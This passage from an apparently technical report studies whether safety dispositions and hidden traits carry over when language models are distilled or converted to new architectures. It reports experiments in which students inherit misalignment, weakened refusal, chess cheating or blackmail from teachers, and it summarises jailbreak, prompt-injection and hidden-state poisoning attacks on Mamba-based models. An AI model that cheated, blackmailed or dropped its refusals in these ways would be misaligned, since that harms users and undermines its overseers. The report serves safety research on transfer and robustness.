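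Copying weights during a conversion could therefore preserve dangerous abilities that safety training only suppressed. It might also preserve good behavior that the training prompts never elicit. A student pretrained from scratch would not get suppressed abilities from the teacher's outputs, but it could learn them from its own pretraining data.

### Whether a consistent character fills the gap

Language models often generalize from a few examples as if they were learning a character, which makes their behavior in rare situations less uncertain than the formal argument suggests. Tang and Yen used just 22 short scenarios to change how Qwen3-32B weighed harm to people, and a few hundred roleplay answers affected blackmail in the Gemini swaps. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that removing every training answer that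 visibly showed a teacher's unusual habits made little difference to how often students could describe them, though transfer was much weaker to a student with a different base model.

This is a good answer to the purely formal version of the argument. A pretrained network would never learn most of the functions that fit a set of prompts. A student that has learned to be careful in a thousand situations will probably be careful in the next one.

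It doesn't settle which character the student learns, though. A student could consistently ask before any irreversible action, or consistently ask only before deleting files. The associations that make up a character also come largely from pretraining, so a new base model may infer a different character from the same examples. Some of the teacher's behavior may not follow from its general character. If the developer fixed a specific failure in the teacher with a few hundred examples, that failure could return in a student that learns only the general character.

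### Ways to choose better prompts

The most direct remedy is to include rare situations on purpose. If 1,000 of the 100,000 training prompts involve the situation described earlier, the same 5-nat gap adds 0.05 to the average loss, as much as all the ordinary prompts combined.

Small sets of this kind can help even after distillation. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, argue that rare, context-dependent behavior gets too little attention in distillation data. They adjusted small transformer students using pairs of good and bad answers, with a penalty for changing the students' predictions on other text. In the GPT-2 students, their measure of preference for the good answer improved by 5.3% to 8.6% on ethics and by 1.6% to 4.8% on truthfulness. Perplexity rose by at most 1.6%. The gains are modest, and the measure is based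 on the probabilities the students assign to given answers rather than on what they would write.

The added prompts should resemble situations that could occur. Stanton and colleagues found that training on random noise or unrelated images made students match their teacher less well. Realistic variety can help even if it makes the training loss worse. Students trained on the most heavily altered images agreed with their teacher on as little as 60% of the training data, but they agreed with it more often on the test data than students trained with some milder alterations.

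Pairs of prompts that differ in one important respect are especially useful because they exclude simpler rules that would otherwise fit. For the office assistant, one prompt could involve deleting a file that has a backup and the other deleting the only copy. If the teacher asks permission only before deleting the only copy, the student can't match it on both prompts with a rule about deletion alone.

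Developers can't list every rare situation in advance, but they can search for them by running the teacher and a partly trained student on a large pool of prompts and inspecting the prompts with the highest divergence. A pool of 10 million real requests would contain about 10 examples of a one-in-a-million situation. If the search finds them, a language model can write 100 variations of each, which gives the 1,000 prompts in the calculation above.

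Many of the highest divergences will come from harmless differences in wording, so it helps to measure divergence separately on the tokens where an answer commits to refusing, complying or expressing doubt. One can also train several students with different seeds and look for prompts on which they disagree, since the training data has probably not settled the behavior there. Neither approach can find a situation that is missing from the prompt pool. A disagreement may also reveal a fault in the teacher that the student should not copy.

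Written reasons can also narrow down what the student learns. "Shall I go ahead?" fits either of the office assistant's rules, while "This can't be undone, so shall I go ahead?" favors the broader one. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), training students only on a teacher's responses to harmful prompts made them less safe. The paper's explanation is that they failed to learn the principles behind the responses, but it doesn't test whether written reasons would have prevented this. A student can also learn to recite a reason without acting on it, so some prompts should require it to apply the reason in a new setting, such as one involving a payment instead of a file.

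## Hidden traits and the role of a shared base model

Choosing prompts carefully doesn't give a developer full control over what a student learns, because a teacher's traits can pass to the student through text that seems unrelated to them. This effect, called subliminal learning, is usually strongest when both models come from the same base model. A converted student keeps much of its teacher's network, so it may be especially susceptible to it.

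### A preference for owls

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) turned a copy of a language model into a teacher, for example by adding a system prompt about loving owls. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384" and discarded every answer that broke a strict format. Then they fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the remaining answers. This student named owls as its favorite animal much more often than the original model did, and more often than a control student trained on numbers from the original model without the owl prompt.

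Other animals and trees gave similar results, and so did teachers that wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. Misalignment transferred too. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the teacher's mathematical reasoning also gave harmful answers, even though a filter had kept only correct solutions that looked aligned.

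Cloud and colleagues checked the data for subtle references to the traits that a filter could have missed. Language models used as classifiers could not reliably detect the traits, and the researchers found no sign of them when they read many examples by hand.

Transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student had different base models. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano student but not those of a Qwen2.5 student. Preferences did transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. *Nature* published the study in 2026, and Nature Asia's summary lists the simplicity of the traits as a limitation.

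### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start with the same weights. The teacher first takes one small training step toward some trait. If the student then takes one small step toward imitating the teacher's outputs, on any text, the student's weights can't move away from the teacher's.

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Its owl score is a, and its number score is a + b. Both weights start at 1, so the owl score is 1 and the number score is 2. Training the teacher to love owls raises its a to 2, which also raises its number score to 3.

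The student still has both weights at 1 and trains only on their sum, the number score, which has to rise from 2 to 3. Both weights affect the sum equally, so gradient descent raises them equally. A step of size 0.1 takes each weight to 1.1, and the owl score rises to 1.1 even though the training never used it. If training continues until the number score reaches 3, both weights end at 1.5, and the student's owl score has risen half as much as the teacher's did.

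The general argument is short if the student minimizes squared error. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be a table of how much each output on the training text changes with each weight. For a small change, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ, and a training step of size η moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

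A square can't be negative, so the overlap can't be either, and the student moves toward the teacher or at right angles to it. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's new trait left its outputs on the training text unchanged. In the owl example, the overlap is 0.1.

Suppose the student starts with a = 1 and b = 3 instead. Its owl score is the same as before, but its number score is 4. Training it to match the teacher's number score of 3 lowers both weights, and the owl score falls to 0.9 after one step. The owl score would rise by chance from some other starting points, so the theorem gives no guarantee unless the student and teacher share starting weights. A student with a new architecture may not have a weight that corresponds to a.

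The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary for subliminal learning. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) studied small image classifiers with two output layers that read the same internal representation. One output layer named handwritten digits and the other produced meaningless numbers. The teacher learned to recognize digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's meaningless numbers on images of random noise. The student could then recognize digits better than chance, even when its hidden layers started from fresh random weights or belonged to a convolutional network, a different architecture from the teacher's. But its output layers had to match the teacher's. When the researchers randomized the student's digit layer, its accuracy fell to chance.

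### A direction in the model's activity

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of what the student learns. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behavior in some direction. Blank and colleagues measured the average effect of a system prompt such as "You love cats" on a transformer's activity:

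v = average of [h(cat prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

where h is the activity in the residual stream and x is a request for numbers. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activity in nearly the same direction.

They also tested whether this direction, v, causes the transfer. Adding v to a model with no cat prompt was enough for its numbers to pass on the preference, and removing v from a teacher with the prompt eliminated nearly all of the effect. The account predicts which traits will transfer. Steering couldn't make Qwen2.5-7B prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't acquire those preferences from numbers.

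A steering vector for cats makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes its choices on unrelated text, including which numbers it writes. Filters remove the talk about cats but leave the odd choices of numbers. A student built from the same model can reproduce those choices by learning the vector, and it then also acquires the preference for cats. In an unrelated model, the same odd choices have no particular connection to cats.

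Transfers between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, both transformers, failed as this account predicts. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that named the animal before training, then after it:

| Animal | Qwen student, OLMo teacher | OLMo student, Qwen teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 / 1.2 | 1.5 / 1.7 |
| Dog | 10.1 / 5.2 | 11.9 / 13.2 |
| Tiger | 8.4 / 2.6 | 11.3 / 6.2 |

When Qwen2.5-7B was both teacher and student, the rate for cats rose from 2.0% to 67.7%. The numbers it generated had almost no effect on Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes, whose rates changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points.

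In these experiments, the preference transferred only when Blank and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves a model's own weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. It didn't transfer when they trained all the weights, as most conversions do in their main distillation stage. But training all the weights is weak protection against transfer, since other researchers have found transfer under full training in a smaller transformer.

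### Transfer between different base models

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) revised the view that subliminal learning needs a shared base. The study used Pythia models with 160 million parameters, including versions with different starting weights or a different order of pretraining data, as well as larger Pythia models and OLMo models with a billion parameters. The teachers learned to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one specific animal, then wrote number sequences. Each student trained on 10,000 of these sequences.

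The score was the probability that a student gave to the animal's name, minus the probability that a matched control student gave to it. Most transfers between different models had little or no effect, so Tang and colleagues counted how many students scored higher than every control for the same pair of models. The count was far above chance in every condition they tested. Subliminal learning therefore doesn't require the two models to share starting weights, pretraining data, size or model family.

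It was much weaker without them, though. Among students that beat every control, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when the teacher and student were the same Pythia model and 2.5 points between Pythia and OLMo. The first figure combines four animals, while the second is for dogs alone. Here are the results for dogs in every row:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
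|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 96% | 49.0 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 54% | 10.4 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 28% | 3.3 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 14% | 5.6 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In the lower rows, the medians overstate the usual effect because they leave out the large majority of students, which didn't beat the controls. Many of the strongest transfers between Pythia models also came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability.

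Tang and colleagues describe Pythia and OLMo as different architectures, but both are transformers that differ in their details. The result therefore shows that a trait can pass between model families, but not whether it can pass to a recurrent student.

On-policy distillation with soft labels, by contrast, transferred a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The new teachers learned the preference from about 8,000 invented documents that mentioned in passing how much people love bears. Students then wrote continuations of ordinary text, with animal references screened out, and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The pairs included Pythia models of different sizes, Pythia with a version of OLMo, and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, so every student was again a transformer. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the unrelated teacher passed on more of the preference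 than a teacher built from the student's own base model.

Hardly any text was necessary. A few hundred different samples, each used many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 samples did.

A teacher's own score did not always predict how much of a trait its students would acquire. When the statements about bears came at the start of the invented documents instead of the end, the teacher's preference for bears was about as strong, but its students acquired much less of it. Swapping the teacher and student could also change the result. Pythia-160M passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little of it from any of them. A developer can't assume that a trait won't transfer just because a test found it weak in the teacher or because it failed to transfer in the opposite direction.

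### Which tokens carry the trait

Soft labels can contain evidence of a trait even when the text doesn't. A teacher that loves bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability at many points in ordinary text, and a student that matches the probabilities learns this preference directly. Tang and colleagues found that tokens related to bears were among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the untuned model.

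The researchers then removed 43 tokens for animal names from the loss and trained on the teacher's ten most likely remaining tokens. Transfer within the same Pythia model dropped sharply but stayed above zero, while transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M almost disappeared. Much of the transfer between different models therefore seems to depend on words connected to the trait, whose meaning the models share. The transfer that remained within a single model could come from a hidden signal specific to that model or from related words that the researchers didn't remove.

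If refusal works the same way, a teacher that has become less willing to refuse might assign slightly lower probabilities to words such as "sorry" and "cannot" on harmless prompts. Screening the prompts and answers would not remove this signal. A developer could leave such words out of the loss on harmless prompts, but this works only for faults someone has already identified, and it would also remove part of the signal for good refusals.

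Number sequences don't mention the trait, so the signal must come from the numbers themselves. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. The new sequences preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. A teacher's preference for certain numbers therefore accounts for much of the transfer in some models, while the order of the numbers matters more in others.

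Faint associations in ordinary text may also carry a trait between unrelated models, as in the transfer of attitudes that Draganov and colleagues found. A comment on the post *subliminal learning across models* suggests that numbers may work in much the same way. Each training token shifts the student's weights slightly, and these shifts mostly cancel out unless many point in the same direction. With numbers, that direction seems to vary from model to model.

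A teacher can even pass on a trait by choosing text that it didn't write. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a method that scores each pair of preferred and rejected answers in an existing preference dataset:

w = [log P(y⁺ | x, s) − log P(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x)]

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer to prompt x, y⁻ is the rejected one, and s is a system prompt that describes a trait. The score is high if the system prompt makes the teacher favor the preferred answer more strongly. DPO on pairs chosen by this score made all the student models more sycophantic or more misaligned than DPO on random pairs, even though the students were different models from the teacher. A developer who pretrains a new base and uses the old model only to select preference data could therefore still transfer some of the old model's faults.

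The same paper describes SALVE, a method for looking for such effects by searching for the system prompt that best explains the preferences in a dataset. SALVE could find prompts that described the hidden trait when given the selected data, and it almost always returned generic prompts when given random data.

### Misalignment, refusal and learned skills

Favorite animals are a poor stand-in for dispositions such as honesty, and a teacher's attitude toward an animal may not always transfer along with the subject. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) used students of a cat-loving teacher to guide an image generator, which then drew cats more often. The effect depended mostly on the subject and hardly at all on whether the teacher loved or hated cats. Experiments with more serious traits show that attitudes can transfer too, but in nearly all of them the teacher and student share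 a base model.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether misalignment passes from teacher to student in several transformers. They made each teacher by fine-tuning an aligned model on one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, and started each student from the same aligned model. The students then trained on harmless prompts covering many subjects. With Llama-3.1-8B, the original model gave coherent but misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers averaged 83.3%. The rate reached 57.6% in students trained on the teachers' filtered written answers and 67.2% in students that learned on-policy.

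The on-policy training might have worked by reinforcing a few bad answers that the students happened to write. To check, Askin and colleagues ran another set of experiments in which they removed misaligned answers before each update. After three passes through the prompts, these students were just as misaligned as those trained without the filter. Training on mathematics problems transferred much less misalignment than training on varied everyday prompts, and on-policy students trained on mathematics reached only 24.5%.

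The teacher's scores mattered more than which model wrote the text. One Qwen3-14B teacher had learned to give harmful medical tutoring, and its students averaged 52.8% misaligned answers across four kinds of prompt. When this teacher instead scored answers from a model that had learned to write misaligned sports summaries, the students averaged 51.7%. When the sports model scored the medical model's answers, the students averaged only 12.8%. Using text from a trusted model therefore offers little protection if an untrusted model supplies the soft labels.

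Good dispositions transferred in the same experiments. Students that had become misaligned returned almost to their original level of alignment after learning from an aligned teacher, with every method the researchers used. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training, which a newly pretrained base model lacks, made this easier.

Refusal can weaken through harmless data as well. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, suppressed the refusal direction in two transformers, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each altered model answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and an unaltered copy of the same model trained on the answers. The researchers then sent harmful requests to both and calculated how much of the damage had transferred:

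τ = (student's unsafe rate − control student's rate) / (altered teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of the requests and its student to 60%, compared with 4% for the original teacher and 6% for the control student. The Qwen student therefore took on 54/88 of the damage (τ = 0.61). The Llama student took on 25 to 32% of the damage at the two strongest settings. Milder damage barely affected it. When its teacher gave unsafe answers 45% of the time, it did so 5% of the time.

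Each rate comes from only 100 requests. Konig and colleagues also didn't try suppressing random directions, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the teacher in general rather than from weakening refusal.

Subliminal learning also happens in hybrids such as Qwen3.5-9B, which picked up the habit of answering in French. Dubiński and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6 models, which appear to share that hybrid design, and again gave each teacher and student the same base. One teacher learned to count letters in lists of words. Training a student on this teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions raised the student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. Another teacher, which cheated at chess, passed the habit on through number sequences. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

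These results also limit the steering-vector account. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on letter counting, and it reached 48.8%. When the correct count was higher than any in the vector's training data, the vector got no answers right, while the subliminal student got 11.1% right. The student apparently learned something that a single direction couldn't reproduce.

The skill didn't transfer to a student with a different base model. Nemotron 3 Nano, a hybrid from the same family as Nemotron 3 Super, scored 9.5% at letter counting after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, about the same as its control student's 9.3%. It reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly, so it was able to learn the skill. Nano and the Qwen teacher differ in both pretraining and design, so the experiment doesn't show which difference prevented the transfer.

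### Converting the old model or starting afresh

A converted student is even closer to its teacher than the students in most of these experiments. Cloud and colleagues' students started from the weights the teacher had before it acquired the trait. A conversion normally starts from the finished teacher, so a trait stored in the copied weights is already in the student when distillation begins. Distillation could then reinforce the trait, because the student is trained to match outputs that the trait has influenced.

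This suggests that hidden traits, good and bad, will pass more easily into a converted model than into one pretrained from scratch. That is an inference, because no published study appears to have tested subliminal learning from a transformer into a state-space model or compared converted models with newly pretrained ones.

Some indirect evidence supports this. A conversion usually keeps the teacher's output layer, and matching output layers mattered most in Brockers and colleagues' image classifiers. Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of copied weights in *Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models*. They trained a tiny transformer to give two labels to simple sentences, then distilled only one of the labels into students with the same architecture. A probe could read the other label 74% of the time from a student that started with the teacher's weights, and 62 to 63%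 of the time from students with fresh weights, where guessing would give 50%. But when the distillation used different sentences, the gap almost disappeared, at 72% against 70%.

Replacing the attention layers could also weaken a hidden trait. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, letter counting transferred better when they trained only the attention weights of both models. This suggests that attention weights can carry a hidden trait. Converting a model to a new architecture changes how the network uses those weights.

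For a new architecture pretrained from scratch, signals that depend on shared weights will probably be weak. Faults can still transfer through ordinary answers, as when a hybrid trained on Gemma's answers learned to blackmail, or through soft labels that raise the probability of related words. Tang and colleagues tested the case where the successor is another transformer with different starting weights. Training on numbers transferred little of the preference between unrelated models, but on-policy soft labels transferred it in most pairs.

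The choice therefore depends on how much the developer trusts the old model. A shared base may help preserve good dispositions that are too extensive for any set of prompts to show, but it may also pass on faults that no test has found. One compromise is to convert a checkpoint from before the suspect training and use the finished model as the teacher. The copied weights would not contain faults from that training, but the teacher and student would still share a base, as they did in the owl experiment.

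A direct test with small models would take fairly little compute. Researchers could plant a harmless preference in a transformer, then train three hybrids on the same filtered text from that model. They would convert the first hybrid from the altered transformer, convert the second from the original, and pretrain the third from scratch. Comparing the first two would show how much of the preference came with the copied weights, and comparing the second with the third would show how much a shared base adds to what the student learns from the text.

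## Whether resistance to adversarial inputs carries over

A student model can refuse every plainly worded dangerous request and still comply when someone rewords one to get around its refusals. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave correctly on inputs designed to make it fail. Most research on whether distillation transfers this robustness uses image classifiers, where robustness is easier to define.

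Attacks on image classifiers may change each pixel by up to a small limit, often 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People barely notice such a change, but it can make an ordinary classifier misclassify every image. Robust accuracy is the share of images the classifier still gets right when a program searches for the most damaging change within the limit.

Text has no comparable limit, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewording can preserve it. Researchers instead try a set of attacks on a language model and report how often the attacks succeed. These include jailbreaks, which are meant to make the model do something it would normally refuse, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in text the model is processing, such as a web page. A low success rate may only mean that the researchers didn't try the right attack.

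### Why matching the teacher on normal inputs isn't enough

Suppose a classifier receives two numbers for each image, which are 1 and 0.1 for cats and −1 and −0.1 for dogs. The teacher's score is the first number, and the student's is ten times the second. Both models score every cat 1 and every dog −1, so the student matches the teacher's scores exactly.

An attacker then lowers both numbers for a cat by 0.2. The teacher's score falls to 0.8, which still means "cat", while the student's falls to −1, which means "dog". Normal images don't determine which rule the student learns, just as ordinary prompts don't determine how it behaves in rare situations. Attackers look for the inputs on which the student fails, so the rarity of those inputs doesn't protect it.

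*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) reports an extreme case of this. The teacher classified 84.41% of images correctly under normal conditions and 45.75% under attack. After distillation on normal images, the student classified 92.49% correctly under normal conditions but only 5.46% under attack.

### Training on perturbed inputs

Their remedy, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), trains the student to give the teacher's normal answer even when an attack has altered the image. For each training image x with correct label y, the program first searches for the change δ, within the allowed limit, that most increases the student's error. It then adjusts the student to reduce

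L = α t² · KL(S(x + δ), T(x)) + (1 − α) · CE(S(x), y)

S and T are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and CE is the ordinary loss for predicting the correct label. The temperature t divides both models' scores before softmax, which spreads out the probabilities in the first term. Goldblum and colleagues usually set α to 1, which removes the second term.

In the earlier example, ARD would penalize the student for scoring the altered cat at −1 when the teacher scored the original at 1. The student could reduce that penalty only by relying more on the first number.

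These are the results for MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The brackets give each teacher's own accuracy on normal images and under attack:

| Teacher | Student's training | Normal images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct labels, altered images | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| Robust ResNet18 (76.54%, 44.46%) | Distillation on normal images | 76.86% | 38.21% |
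| Robust ResNet18 | ARD | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| Robust WideResNet (84.92%, 56.61%) | Distillation on normal images | 85.60% | 21.69% |
| Robust WideResNet | ARD | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| Ordinary ResNet18 (94.75%, 0.0%) | Distillation on normal images | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet18 | ARD | 84.18% | 44.61% |

Distillation on normal images sometimes transferred much of the teacher's robustness, but how much depended on the teacher. ARD worked better than this with every teacher in the table, even one that had no robustness. Most of the student's robustness therefore came from training on altered images. A robust teacher added 3 to 4 points to what the student could learn from correct labels alone.

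Adding images altered to fool the teacher raised the robust accuracy of ordinary distillation only from 38.21% to 38.33%. ARD did worse when the student was trained to match the teacher's answer to the altered image instead of its answer to the original. ARD took about 41 hours on one GPU, compared with 5 for ordinary distillation, because it searches for new attacks throughout training. A faster version took as little time as ordinary distillation but reached only 37.07% robust accuracy.

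### Why the most robust teacher may not be the best one

Later methods mostly change the teacher's role. Lee and Chung (2025) explain in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* that RSLAD uses the teacher's outputs to build the attacks, while AdaAD uses both models to search for changes to the image. IAD relies less on the teacher where its answers under attack seem unreliable. IGDM also transfers information about how the teacher's output responds to small image changes.

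The choice of teacher can matter more than the choice of method. In the same study, a teacher with 73.71% robust accuracy produced a student with 44.07%, while a teacher with 56.94% produced a student with 52.21%. The more robust teacher was much more confident on images altered to fool the student.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) traces a student's failure to inherit robustness to images that it can't learn to classify robustly. Lee and Chung trained 60 models of each student architecture and counted the training images that all 60 got wrong under attack. There were 8,979 for MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for a much larger network. If the teacher is confident about such an image, the student can match it only by memorizing irrelevant details, which an attacker can exploit. They proved this for a simplified two-layer network, where a teacher that is uncertain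 about these images avoids the problem.

They then compared a confident teacher with an uncertain one using five methods. These are the students' robust accuracies:

| Method | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% |

Changing the architecture could create the same mismatch in language models. A transformer teacher may recognize an attack from the exact wording of an earlier message, which a recurrent student may be unable to recall. In that case, training the student to match the teacher's confident refusal could teach it to recognize only the attacks in the training set. This remains a conjecture, because Lee and Chung's student models were smaller convolutional networks.

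### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

In *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) tested whether adversarial robustness transfers between two very different types of image architecture. They used convolutional networks such as ResNet, which apply small filters across an image, and vision transformers, which divide it into patches and use attention.

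Their method adds a third term to the usual distillation loss:

‖∇ₓCE(S(x), y) − ∇ₓCE(T(x), y)‖

The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when each pixel changes slightly. In the cat example, the teacher's score depends only on the first number and the student's only on the second. Their scores on normal images are identical, but their gradients are completely different, so this term would detect the bad copy without any attacks.

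The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The small attack changes each pixel by less than one step out of 255, and the larger one by up to 2.6 steps.

| Teacher and student | Student matches | Normal images | Small attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer to ResNet18 | Outputs | 69.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Vision transformer to ResNet18 | Outputs and gradients | 60.0% | 32.7% | 3.3% |
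| Robust ResNet50 to ResNet18 | Outputs | 66.3% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Robust ResNet50 to ResNet18 | Outputs and gradients | 54.2% | 37.5% | 9.2% |
| Robust ResNet50 to ResNet50 | Outputs and gradients | 58.8% | 42.2% | 12.4% |
| Robust ResNet50 to vision transformer | Outputs and gradients | 77.7% | 50.4% | 11.1% |

The robust ResNet50 teacher scored 59.4% under the small attack and 49.0% under the larger one. Its vision transformer student kept most of the teacher's robustness to the small attack but little to the larger one. A student with the teacher's own architecture lost about as much, so the change of architecture probably wasn't the main cause of the loss. The comparison isn't exact, because the vision transformer was pretrained and the ResNet students started from scratch.

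The ResNet18 student that matched its vision transformer teacher's gradients also scored higher than the teacher under the small attack, where the teacher scored only 24.6%.

Other work suggests that training matters more than architecture for robustness. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* summarizes a 2021 comparison in which the two kinds of network were about equally robust after the same training. *MMT-ARD* (2025) used two teachers to train models that process images and text, and both ResNet and vision transformer students improved. With ResNet-101, accuracy rose by 3.64 points on normal images and 2.52 points under attack.

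### Distilling refusals in ten languages

Language models can become less robust even when their training data consists of refusals. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* used OpenAI's o1-mini to answer about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. It then trained three student models, all transformers with earlier safety training, on the written answers.

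The test was a different benchmark, MultiJail, with 3,150 prompts, also in ten languages. On this benchmark, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time. The students' rates were:

| Student | Before distillation | After all answers | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

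The increase for Llama was not statistically significant, but the increases for the other two models were. Larger models from the same three families also became less safe. The main runs used LoRA, but training all of Gemma's weights did similar damage, with a rate of 19.8%.

Qwen gave fewer incoherent answers but more unsafe ones in Swahili and Javanese, which were in the test but not in the training data. Llama's unsafe rate in these languages fell by about 3 points.

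The paper offers three explanations. About a third of o1-mini's answers were "boundary" responses, which discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of simply declining. A student might learn to engage with such subjects without learning where to stop. The student may also have amplified the teacher's weaknesses, or forgotten some of its earlier training. All three students also got worse at school mathematics, which fits the forgetting explanation.

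The researchers tested the first explanation by training only on simple refusals. That made Llama and Qwen safer than before distillation and undid more than half the damage to Gemma. It didn't restore the lost mathematical ability. Removing the boundary answers also made the training set at least a third smaller, so less training may account for some of the improvement.

This repair has a drawback for a developer who wants to preserve the old model's dispositions. The teacher's careful answers to sensitive questions may be worth keeping, and a student trained only on short refusals would get no examples of them. Pairing each careful answer with a similar request that the teacher refuses might teach the student which requests to answer and which to refuse, though the study didn't test this.

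### Attacks on a recurrent model's memory

How much a recurrent layer forgets depends on the text it reads, so an attacker can write text that makes it forget. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) tested this with questions about a research abstract that appeared before the attack text. A score of 0 meant guessing and 1 meant perfect recall.

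Mamba's score fell from 0.242 to an average of 0.091 across seven attacks. Pythia, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data, did not get worse on average, but it started at only 0.033 and could not fall much further. SmolLM3, a stronger transformer, stayed close to 1 throughout. Mamba-2 resisted these seven attacks better than Mamba, but other attacks designed for Mamba-2 reduced its score to zero.

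Attention layers reduced the weakness but didn't remove it. Jamba, a hybrid in which seven eighths of the layers are Mamba layers, had almost perfect recall under the same seven attacks. However, adding similar text before a prompt injection raised the injection's success rate against Jamba from 49.0% to 74.3%. The same addition raised the rate from 40.3% to 51.0% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama transformer and lowered it from 27.2% to 16.5% in a 70-billion-parameter one.

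The injection results don't isolate the effect of architecture, because the three models had different training and the added text also contained tricks that work on transformers. None of the models had been converted from another architecture, and the tests didn't measure refusal. The results still matter for dispositions, because an attack that erases a system prompt from the recurrent state could remove the rules a model was following.

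Le Mercier and colleagues also found that unusually strong activity in a group of Mamba's middle layers closely tracked the loss of recall, which developers could monitor as a warning sign. In later work, they used this signal to build a detector that identified attacked documents with an F1 score of 99.3%, a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. They tested the detector only on résumé screening.

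### What to train directly

A converted student may inherit its teacher's refusals of plain requests, and recurrent models can represent refusal in much the same way as transformers. The student may also inherit its teacher's weaknesses. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that distilling one transformer's harmless answers into another from a different family made the two share more weaknesses.

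A developer's newer model can also be less robust than its predecessor. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models against the same two families of automated attack. The attacks succeeded 8.19% of the time against the newest, Fable 5.1, 2.72% against its predecessor, Fable 5, and 5.76% against Opus 4.8.

Direct training on difficult contexts can help a great deal, at least in transformers. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, set out to extend a model's safeguards beyond the first few tokens of its answers. They constructed a teacher by combining the scores of the aligned model and its base model:

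teacher's score = 1.2 × aligned score − 0.2 × base score

If the aligned model gives a token a score of 2 and the base model gives it 5, the teacher gives it 1.4. This pushes the student further in the direction that safety training moved the model. The method also uses 330 harmful examples to penalize tokens that the base model still scores highly in harmful contexts.

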